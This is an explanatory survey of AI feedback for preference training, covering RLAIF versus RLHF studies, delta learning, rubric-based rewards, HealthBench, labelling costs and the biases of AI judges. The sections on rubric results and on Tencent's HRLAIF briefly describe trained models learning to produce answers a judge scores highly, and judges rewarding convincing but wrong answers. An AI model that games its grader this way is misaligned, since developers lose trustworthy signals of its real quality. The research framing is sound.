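*Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), from Fudan University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reduces the constitution to one general principle, such as "best for humanity". The judge, a Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters, first writes its own answer, then uses it as a reference to criticise two candidate answers and choose between them. The labels still depend on human judgement beyond the principle, because Meta had already trained the judge using human comparisons.

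### The same pairs with human and AI labels

NVIDIA's tests did not settle how much the labeller matters. To investigate this, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 Large relabel pairs that people had already compared. The pairs covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

To label summaries, the researchers prompted the judge with definitions of coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and asked it to explain which of two summaries was better. They then added the explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=", and recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Because the order of the summaries affected the judge's choice, they repeated the process with the order reversed and averaged the results.

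With the best prompt for each task, the judge agreed with the human label on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Lee and colleagues consider 78.0% good because human labellers agree with one another on 73% to 77% of the summary dataset. For summaries, however, they tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident, which makes its task easier. Two smaller versions of PaLM 2 agreed with the human labels less often, on 73.8% and 62.7% of summary pairs.

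Choosing the prompt also took human labels. The researchers tried up to 11 prompts per task on 3,000 to 4,000 labelled examples. For summaries, the best prompt raised agreement by only 1.9 points over the simplest one, but human evaluators preferred the model trained on the best prompt's labels to the one trained on the simplest prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for length. A few thousand human labels therefore noticeably affected a much larger set of AI labels.

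To compare the labellers, the team trained two reward models for each task, one on the human labels and one on the AI labels, and used each to train the same starting model with reinforcement learning. People then judged the resulting models' answers. The length correction estimates which answers they would have chosen if all had been equally long.

| Verdict of human evaluators | As recorded | Corrected for length |
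|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to starting model | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to starting model | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to starting model | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLHF preferred to starting model | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers: starting model | 64% | 64% |
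| Harmless answers: RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

RLAIF and RLHF were statistically indistinguishable on summaries and helpful dialogue, and RLAIF did clearly better on harmlessness. The harmlessness result is hard to interpret because Anthropic's crowdworkers supplied the human labels while Google's evaluators judged the responses, and the two groups may have understood harm differently. On summaries, more than half of each method's apparent gain over the starting model came from writing longer summaries.

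The reward models trained on human labels predicted human choices better than those trained on AI labels. On summaries, for example, they matched 79.3% of held-out human labels, against 74.2%. The AI labels recorded these people's preferences less accurately, yet they produced equally good models. This may be because the starting model, the smallest in the PaLM 2 family, had obvious faults that either kind of labeller would catch. If so, the lost accuracy could matter more for a model whose remaining faults are subtle.

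Lee and colleagues also tried a judge no larger than the model being trained. Its labels matched people's on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. In another version, the judge scored each summary from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, and the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This version has no separate reward model that could become outdated as training proceeds, and evaluators preferred its summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time.

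For helpful dialogue, the same model served as the judge and as the starting point for training, and evaluators preferred the trained version 66% of the time. This supports the argument that a model can improve by applying judgement it already has, without new information about human preferences. In a test on summaries, adding AI labels to human labels worked no better than using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues advise against relying on AI labels in fields such as medicine and law, where they regard trained human experts as the gold standard.

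### From AI-judged pairs to pairs without a judge

These experiments used models from 2022 and 2023, and open developers have since taken AI feedback further. Lambert calls UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, the first prominent synthetic preference dataset and credits it with making DPO popular. GPT-4 had been trained with RLHF, so UltraFeedback needed no new human comparisons but still relied on what GPT-4 had learned from earlier ones.

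Tülu 3, released by the Allen Institute for AI in 2024, used a similar method on a larger scale. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) summarises the process. Several strong models answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the Tülu team paired the highest-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one, then used DPO to train its model to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The scoring cost about $10,000, or less than four cents a prompt. People still decided which prompts to include and what GPT-4o should reward, but they did not have to compare the answers.

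Geng and colleagues then removed the judge but kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-parameter starting model. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 wrote all the chosen answers, and a version half its size wrote all the rejected ones. The resulting model matched Tülu 3's average over 11 benchmarks, and generating the data took about 6% of the computation.

This is surprising because the model that wrote the chosen answers was no better than the model in training, and imitating weaker answers usually makes a model worse. A small experiment with bold section headings shows the difference between imitation and comparison. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings reduced the average to 4.4. Training it instead with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over those with two raised the average to 81.1. When both answers had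 three headings, the average stayed close to 5.9, and reversing the preference lowered it to 1.1.

A simple calculation suggests why weak answers can help. A model's weights can be treated as a vector, which lets us measure how far the model points in the correct direction. If the better of two weak models scores −0.1 and the worse scores −0.3, imitating either would mislead a good model, but the difference between them, (−0.1) − (−0.3) = +0.2, points the right way. The difference also contains movement in irrelevant directions, which could outweigh the benefit. Geng and colleagues prove that, for logistic regression, a simple classifier, training on such a difference can improve an already strong model with high probability.

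The 81 headings also show a limit of the method. The pairs taught the model to add headings but not when to stop, so it turned nearly every word into a heading. Someone has to decide how long, warm or cautious a response should be, whereas more correct arithmetic is always better. The benchmarks in the main experiment mostly tested knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following, so they provide little evidence about matters of taste.

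The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used the same idea to build the preference pairs described earlier. The human contribution was the choice of prompts, whatever judgements shaped the two models that wrote the answers, and the assumption that the larger model is better in the ways that matter.

### AI feedback without comparisons

By 2026, developers were also using AI feedback that doesn't require pairs of answers. Lambert describes rubrics for tasks that have no single correct answer, such as asking a museum curator to suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. The example rubric has five strict criteria, including one that requires exactly five artefacts, and five looser ones, including one about engaging language. A language model can write the rubric as well as grade answers against it. In one template for science questions, the model receives the question and an ideal answer,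 then writes 7 to 20 weighted criteria, with negative weights for common mistakes. People may still need to supply or check the ideal answer, but they no longer need to compare the answers being graded.

Another method, on-policy distillation, gives feedback on every token. The model in training, called the student, writes an answer, and a stronger teacher model calculates how probable it would have found each token. The training signal for a token is

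log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.1, the signal is about +1.4, and training makes the token more likely. If the probabilities are reversed, the signal is about −1.4. Lambert lists Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the leading models trained with new forms of distillation. Human preferences affect this step through the prompts and the teacher's earlier training.

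A model can also act as its own teacher if it receives extra information. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, used this approach to train its Composer 2.5 coding model. A judging model checked Composer's work against a list of common bugs and inserted a hint where it found a bug. Cursor then trained Composer to write more like it would have with the hint.

Some current recipes still use human comparisons. NVIDIA, for instance, trained its Nemotron models on both human preference data from Scale AI and feedback from language models. Lambert recommends that new teams try AI feedback first but expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. One possible reason developers keep paying for human data is that it gives them finer control over a model's behaviour in real products, but Lambert notes that nobody has studied whether it does.

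### Whether the gains come from feedback or from a stronger model

A model trained on GPT-4's judgements may improve mainly because it is learning from GPT-4, in which case comparisons could be a needlessly complicated way to transfer GPT-4's ability. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this possibility in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). They noticed that many open projects fine-tuned a model on answers from GPT-3.5 and then trained it on feedback from GPT-4, a much stronger model.

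The researchers reproduced this recipe with several pretrained models. They used 10% of their prompts for fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers and the other 90% for DPO with GPT-4's labels. This sometimes raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval by more than 10 percentage points over fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers alone. AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions on which an AI judge compares each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better for every pretrained model. When GPT-4 supplied both the answers and the labels, the feedback stage added little or nothing.

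Sharma and colleagues illustrate a likely reason with a simulation of 100 possible answers ranked by quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Comparing the student's own answers helps it choose the best ones, but few of those reach the teacher's level, so copying the teacher works better. Feedback could work better than copying if the student sometimes wrote answers better than the teacher's, because it could then reinforce those answers.

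The experiment favoured AI feedback in one respect, because the same model, with the same prompt template, supplied the training labels and judged the results. It is therefore good evidence that early open projects overestimated what the feedback stage contributed. The winning recipe replaced AI comparisons with AI answers, so the experiment doesn't show that those projects needed human labels. The researchers warn against extending the result to RLHF, where people find comparing answers much easier than writing them.

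The finding also doesn't establish that a judge must be stronger than the model it trains. In the helpful dialogue experiment at Google, a model improved under its own judgement, and human evaluators confirmed the gain. Delta learning improved a model without answers or labels from a stronger model. The objection also doesn't apply to a laboratory that already has the best model, since there is no better one whose answers it could train on. It still applies to everyone else, because the models that could write the example answers have improved along with the judges. A team that has already fine-tuned on the best available model's answers should expect less improvement from that model's judgements.

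### When people prefer the answers but find fewer of them satisfactory

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent found a more direct problem in *HRLAIF*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on feedback from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which labelled nine answers to each of 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. Human evaluators then compared the trained model with the starting model on 240 new prompts and marked whether each answer was satisfactory, which required it to be honest, harmless and effective.

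The model trained with basic RLAIF had a win ratio of 58.1% against the starting model, but the share of satisfactory answers fell from 62.9% to 58.3%. Li and colleagues concluded that RLAIF had mostly improved the style of already satisfactory answers. It also added detail, which introduced new mistakes. In one example, the starting model correctly supplied the next line of a classical Chinese poem, while the RLAIF model added a commentary that described the poem inaccurately.

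The AI labels explain much of this. They agreed with human checks on 78% of open questions, but on only 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, which is no better than chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to reward detail and presentation even when the answer was wrong.

The team's remedy, hybrid labelling, added no human preference labels. For mathematics and multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo first checked each final answer against a standard answer. The team ranked every correct response above every incorrect one, had the judge compare reasoning only among correct responses, and left pairs of incorrect responses out of training. Agreement with human checks rose to 80% for mathematics and 82% for multiple choice. They also used AI to find prompts that produced harmful answers, and paired those answers with harmless rewrites. With these changes, 65.0% of the trained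 model's answers were satisfactory, and its win ratio against the starting model was 56.9%.

The test used only 240 prompts. The number of satisfactory answers fell by 11 after basic RLAIF and rose by 5 after hybrid labelling, which could easily be chance. Other evidence supports the fall, however. With further basic RLAIF training, the share of satisfactory answers dropped to 54.6%. After 360 training steps, the average score on four benchmarks had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 under basic RLAIF but was still 47.3 under hybrid labelling.

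Results from a judge of GPT-3.5 Turbo's generation are weak evidence of what AI feedback can do now. Lambert considers that generation too unreliable to supervise training data, and current models can solve most school mathematics problems themselves. But Li and colleagues expected even GPT-4 to solve the problem only partly, because an AI judge cannot check every detail of an answer. On harder questions, a stronger judge may still reward a convincing mistake, and experts may have to supply the standard answers needed to catch it.

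Replacing the AI judge with ordinary human comparisons might not have prevented the decline either. The evaluators found fewer of the RLAIF model's answers satisfactory, but they still preferred the model overall when they compared answers in pairs. Li and colleagues found the problem only because they also asked the evaluators whether each answer was satisfactory.

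## The case for people setting the target and AI supplying the volume

In Tencent's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the labels, but people decided what counted as a satisfactory answer and noticed when training produced fewer of them. Some researchers think this division of labour suits preference training in general. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert argues that synthetic data dominates wherever models have become more reliable than people, as they have at writing most example answers. He says people remain essential for establishing ground truth, guiding training and working at the limits of what models can do. In a lecture, he says that human curation gets progress started and synthetic data then scales it up.

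The argument works only if defining a good answer takes far fewer human judgements than applying that definition to every answer, and if an AI judge can apply it accurately enough to be useful. People who think human labels are scarce can accept that humans should define the target but doubt that a few judgements are enough to define it. Those who expect AI to replace most human labels may doubt that people need to keep checking the AI's judgements.

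### The loop from seed to audit

In outline, a developer repeats four steps:

1. People choose the prompts and define a good answer, using labels, principles or rubrics.
2. The developer calibrates an AI judge, by training it on human labels or adjusting its instructions until it agrees with them.
3. The model in training writes several answers to each prompt, the judge labels them, and training favours the better ones. This continues as the model changes.
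4. People check a sample of new answers and verdicts, then revise the prompts, the target or the judge.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a judge trained on the HelpSteer3 human comparisons, some votes from Arena users, and synthetic safety examples. The judge is a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its assessment. It predicts a helpfulness score for each of two answers and which one people preferred, and its training rewards predictions close to the human judgments. NVIDIA chose this design because several studies had found that generative reward models judge unfamiliar answers better than ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models do.

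*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a later model that NVIDIA trained with the same preference data. For each prompt, the judge compared every pair of the model's answers. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n answers, so 16 answers require 120 comparisons. Doing this for 10,000 prompts would take 1.2 million comparisons, about 30 times the number of human comparisons in HelpSteer3.

NVIDIA also adjusted the rewards for length and gave a bonus to concise answers that kept their quality. Its engineers wrote this part of the target directly into the reward, without collecting new labels.

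The loop only partly solves the problem of stale comparisons, because the judge learned from labels on earlier models' answers. If the new model makes a new kind of mistake, the judge may miss it in all 120 comparisons, so a person has to check the new answers.

### Three ways to store a target

Developers can record what people want as labelled comparisons, written principles or rubrics. Each form loses something different.

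| Form | What it captures | What it loses | How a judge uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled comparisons | Tastes and trade-offs that people find hard to put into words | The reason for each choice | Learns from them in training, or sees a few as examples |
| Written principles | A general intention that people can read, debate and edit | Which principle wins in a conflict, and where borderline cases fall | Reads them as instructions and interprets the words |
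| Rubrics | The facts and requirements of a particular prompt or task | Whatever the writer did not list, and the effect of the answer as a whole | Checks each criterion, or weighs the whole list at once |

In the earlier conversation about dates, it is unclear from the label alone whether the labeller took "any others" to mean other board games or made a mistake. A principle such as "choose the answer that addresses the user's question" also leaves both readings open. A rubric that required at least three activities other than board games would settle the matter, but only for this conversation.

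Developers can combine written criteria with examples. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical benchmark from Alibaba for which physicians wrote 30 yes-or-no criteria per case. They drew on a shared bank of 73 general criteria, such as whether an answer avoids invented drugs, and added requirements specific to the patient. About 42% of the criteria appear in only one case. The researchers also trained a small judge model on examples of physicians' verdicts about whether answers met the criteria.

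### How a rubric becomes a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe how to train a model on rubrics. They argue that a good rubric should reflect expert knowledge, cover the different aspects of quality, give more weight to what matters most, and let a grader check each item without outside information. They had OpenAI models write rubrics for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, guided by a reference answer to each. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria.

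The simplest way to turn a rubric into a reward is to ask a judge whether the answer meets each criterion, then calculate

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of all the weights

The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. They gave a weight of 0.9 to "pitfall" criteria, which an answer met by avoiding a common mistake.

One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, over the first four hours. According to the reference answer, a standard formula gives a total of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the doctor should start with only about 150 mEq because correcting the imbalance too fast is risky. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers. Answer A shows the full calculation and says the case needs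 caution, but recommends giving all 780 mEq in four hours. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains the danger of giving more, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion, shortened | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | No | Yes |
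| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Recognises severe acidosis that needs caution | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Does not overlook the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | **5.3 in all** | **2.7 / 5.3 = 0.51** | **2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49** |

Answer A scores slightly higher than B, even though it recommends five times the reference dose. A physician would presumably choose B. Each rubric item is reasonable, but several minor successes can outweigh a dangerous mistake in a weighted sum.

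The winner also depends on how the judge reads a single item. The full wording of the criterion about the calculation steps requires the answer to then mention the reduced dose, so a strict judge would fail A on it. That would lower A's reward to 0.38 and make B the winner.

During training, the model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the algorithm favoured those with higher rewards. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. The judge can then let a dangerous dose decide the score, even if the rest of the answer is right. This method gave the best results overall, but it makes it harder to trace why an answer received its score.

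The automatic checking used for mathematics and code is the same as a rubric with one criterion that a program can check, such as whether the final number is correct. Rubrics extend this to questions where no program can judge the whole answer, and they can also help on questions where a program can. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which rubrics penalised faulty reasoning that had reached the right result, and other work in which combining rubric rewards with rewards from automatic checking did better than either alone.

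### HealthBench and its physician-written criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, shows how people can write down a target for a whole field. According to Zheng and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria in total and a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations. Physicians gave positive points to desirable behaviour and negative points to undesirable behaviour, and GPT-4.1 determines which criteria an answer meets. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that the physicians had practised in 60 countries and that the benchmark covers seven themes, including emergency referrals and asking for missing context.

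OpenAI also collected human verdicts to test the grader. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 judgements by 186 of the physicians, each on whether an answer met a given criterion. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as they agreed with one another, with both rates ranging from 55% to 75%. Physicians therefore set the target and supplied the labels for checking the grader, while a model graded everything else.

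Doctors' answers don't necessarily score well against such criteria. In OpenAI's tests of April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of their cases, other physicians found that the answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Doctors may write briefly and leave out points they consider obvious. The criteria describe what an ideal answer could include, which is not quite what doctors do or would prefer to read.

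ClinConsensus uses that average to set a minimum, so that an answer can't earn credit for a few scattered points. An answer that meets fewer than 10 criteria gets no credit, and one that meets s criteria gets (s − 9)/21, so 10 criteria earn about 5% and 20 earn about 52%. The minimum would not fix the problem in the bicarbonate example, because every criterion counts equally. ClinConsensus leaves weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

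### What models learned from rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench's rubrics to compare human-written criteria with model-written ones. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
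| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric raised the score by about 8 points, and giving it a rubric based on a reference answer raised it by 12. Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model derived from reference answers. If this holds elsewhere, experts could spend much less time by writing one good answer to each question and letting a model write the criteria.

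GPT-4o-mini judged answers in both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that it scores highly. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in a separate experiment a model trained on science rubrics also improved on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It scored about 7% higher in relative terms than a model trained on a judge's plain scores.

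Writing criteria for each question mattered more than weighting them. Rubrics written for each question did better than a fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the criteria that described pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are poor at predicting which mistakes will matter, a task that often needs human experience.

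### What 100,000 comparisons would cost

The financial case for a mixed approach is easy to calculate. Suppose a human comparison costs $5, an AI comparison costs $0.01, and people label a share h of 100,000 pairs. The total cost is

100,000 × (5h + 0.01(1 − h))

| Share labelled by people | Human labels | AI labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 20% | $100,000 | $800 | $100,800 |
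| 5% | $25,000 | $950 | $25,950 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $990 | $5,990 |
| 0% | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the developer sends 5% of the pairs to people, it saves about 95% of the all-human price, and people still account for 96% of the bill. A cheaper AI judge would therefore save almost nothing, but choosing better which pairs to send to people could save thousands of dollars.

The advantage grows when the model needs fresh labels. Five rounds of 100,000 human comparisons would cost $2.5 million. A developer could instead buy 5,000 human labels at the start for $25,000, have the AI judge label all 500,000 pairs for $5,000, and pay people to check 1,000 new pairs each round for another $25,000. The total would be $55,000.

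These sums leave out some large expenses. Lambert estimates that even a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, so a team that wants only 5,000 labels may have to recruit the labellers itself. Expert rubrics can cost far more than $5 each. Zheng and colleagues report that physicians spent 8 to 16 hours on each case and its criteria, plus 2 to 4 hours on review, and that building 2,500 cases cost roughly 1.6 million yuan. At that rate, 5,000 prompts would cost 3.2 million yuan, or about $450,000, close to the price of labelling all 100,000 comparisons by hand. The mixed approach is therefore cheap only if each piece of expert work guides many AI labels.

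### What developers disclose about the mix

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), AI models generated more than 98% of the data used to align Nemotron-4 340B, partly because human annotation was expensive. But the synthetic data included prompts, answers and dialogues as well as preference rankings, so the figure doesn't show how many of the rankings came from people.

NVIDIA's more recent reports name their sources of human preferences, and the company has released much of the material. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), it published the judge used for RLHF, training data and recipes. That model also learned from automatically checked tasks and more than ten specialist teacher models, so a percentage for the human share would be a poor measure of how much people's preferences influenced the result.

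Anthropic still uses a constitution in 2026, according to Lambert, although its methods have changed substantially since the original Constitutional AI experiment. Outsiders can learn from a constitution what the developer wants, but not how many human labels went into training or checking the models that apply it. The leading laboratories don't publish their mix of human and AI labels. The practices of NVIDIA and other open developers can therefore show that the mixed approach is workable, but not that the strongest models rely on it.

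### Gaps in a written target

Critics can object that a written target never settles every case, so the judge fills the gaps with its own preferences. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online medical consultations, offers a way to measure this. Three AI judges, from Google, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, graded the same answers to 200 cases against 1,797 rubric criteria. Their average scores differed by less than 3%. A panel of physicians using the rubrics gave scores about 7 points higher, mainly because they more readily accepted that an answer met a positive criterion.

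If the physicians' judgement is the target, the AI judges share a bias towards strictness that averaging their scores would not remove. A model trained on these scores might learn to spell out points that a physician would consider already covered. Agreement between AI judges, even from different companies, is therefore poor evidence that they are applying a rubric as its authors intended.

Physicians also read criteria differently. In HealthBench's data, they disagreed in 22.5% of the cases where at least two of them checked the same answer against the same criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences between criteria explained at most 6.9% of the variation in disagreement, and that evaluative wording had only a small effect. Missing context or an ambiguous question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Clearer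 prompts should therefore help, but only a little, because missing context explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case in ways the researchers couldn't predict.

Redrafting the criteria is therefore unlikely to close most of the gaps. When physicians disagree, a label from a randomly chosen physician could go either way, but an AI judge may decide similar cases the same way every time. That would turn disagreement among people into a consistent preference, which training can amplify.

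This objection is a strong reason to check judges against people, but a weaker reason to return to human labels in bulk, because a reward model trained on human comparisons also has to extrapolate to answers that nobody labelled. Developers can narrow the gaps by pairing a written rubric with examples of how people apply it. Zheng and colleagues did this when they trained their small judge on 52,209 verdicts from physicians, but they used GPT-5.1 as their main grader, partly because it had not been trained on the benchmark's own labels.

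### How long a seed lasts

Another objection is that calling the human contribution a "seed" implies that people contribute only once, when developers may need them indefinitely. Meta collected comparisons for Llama 2 in 14 batches, and NVIDIA commissioned HelpSteer3 although it already had HelpSteer2. Rubrics can need renewing even more often, because criteria written for one prompt may be useless for the next. Some expert work also goes unused as models improve. The ClinConsensus team excluded cases on which models already scored above 50%, so the physicians' work on those cases did not go into the benchmark.

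Some evidence suggests that human work can last longer than this. NVIDIA reused the human comparisons behind Nemotron 3 Nano for Nemotron-Cascade 2, and Gunjal's model-written rubrics matched the physicians' own. But those rubrics relied on reference answers, and the trained model's score fell from 35.9% to 32.0% without those answers. Stronger models can write some reference answers in place of experts, but the answers then depend on what those models learned from people earlier.

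The mixed approach is therefore easier to assess if developers report how many human judgements they need in each round, as well as the size of the seed. In the five-round budget above, the audits use as many human judgements as the seed, and by the tenth round they would have used twice as many.

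## How human and AI labels go wrong

Human auditors can correct an AI judge only if they are more reliable than the judge. Lambert's rule of thumb, mentioned earlier, is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have the reverse. He warns that AI labels can have "tricky, unintended second-order effects" on the model trained on them. But he gives no measurements for either half of the rule, and both halves need qualifying.

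### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Suppose that 80% of the target group prefer a concise answer A to a padded answer B, but the labellers are so careless that 30% of their labels flip at random. The share of labels for A becomes

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

The majority still favours A. A developer who knows the flip rate f can also work back from the observed share s:

true share = (s − f) / (1 − 2f) = (0.62 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 0.8

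Estimating the true share this way takes about nine times as many labels as it would if nobody made mistakes.

Suppose an AI judge favours long answers and picks A only 30% of the time. The table compares the two sources, with margins of error that cover 95% of samples.

| Labels on pairs of this kind | Careless people, after correction | Judge that favours length |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80% ± 11 points | 30% ± 4 points |
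| 5,000 | 80% ± 3 points | 30% ± 1 point |
| 50,000 | 80% ± 1 point | 30% ± 0.4 points |

The judge's figure looks more precise at every sample size, and it is always 50 points too low.

An error rate does not show whether the errors are random or systematic. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected published error rates for MT-Bench. Crowd workers were wrong on 19% to 37% of comparisons and AI judges on 15% to 34%. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, describe AI labels as noisier than human ones, but they count any wrong label as noise, including systematic errors.

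Gao and colleagues also tested how random errors affect training. They had a small language model write pairs of summaries or chat replies, and used a larger reward model's choices as the correct labels. They corrupted some of the labels, trained the small model on them with DPO, and counted how often it beat its starting version. The trained model won more than half the time even when 45% of the labels were wrong. Raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%.

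The losses may accelerate because, by the formula above, the useful signal shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2f. The signal falls by a quarter when the error rate f rises from 10% to 20%, but by two-thirds when f rises from 35% to 45%. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model did not help, but discarding the least confident labels sometimes did. The simulated errors did not favour long answers or any other feature, so the experiment shows that training tolerates random errors but does not test whether it tolerates biased ones.

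### Consistent judges can still be wrong

The claim that AI labels have little noise mostly holds. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 AI judges released between 2024 and April 2026. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same pairs again, with reliability scores of at least 0.95 out of 1. But they also had the strongest position bias of the 21, which means the order of the answers affected their verdicts.

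How consistently an AI judge repeats its verdicts depends on the model and its settings. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at a sampling temperature of zero, but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) gave five language models from 2026 the same comparisons twice. On everyday requests, GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 2% of its verdicts and Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 9%.

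To separate bias from such random changes, Lukassen and colleagues also sent each comparison with one irrelevant feature altered. For example, if 4% of verdicts change on a plain repeat and 10% change when the answers swap places, they attribute the extra 6 percentage points to position.

By this measure, swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but at most 6% for the 2026 models. Norman and colleagues found more variation. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

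A small order effect on one task does not guarantee a small one on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on Norman and colleagues' chat questions. But *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that order affected the model's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first in only one.

Developers can remove most of this bias by asking in both orders and averaging, as Google did in its comparison of RLAIF and RLHF. This doubles the number of queries and can also discard information. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four older families of open models as judges and found that 55% of verdicts reversed when the answers swapped places, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Each reversed pair became a tie, even if one answer was clearly better.

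### Length and tone

AI judges used to clearly favor long answers. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices with human labels from Anthropic's dataset. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one.

In a recent study, Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, with a maximum of about 0.01. This is surprising, since even an unbiased judge should show some correlation if fuller answers tend to be better. All the judges used the same instructions, so other prompts might produce different results.

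Tests that add padding to answers have found biases both for and against it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judges preferred padded answers, Claude preferred shorter ones, and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 models penalised padding, and often switched to the worse answer when the better one was padded. Training on labels from such models could make a model too brief, and a correction designed for older judges would make this worse.

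Tone is still a problem. In the same study, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to mathematics and science questions to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and padded others. Together, these changes reduced the five models' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. The original answers in each pair differed in clarity rather than correctness, and an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts could be reasonable. Finding out how many would require human labels on the rewritten answers.

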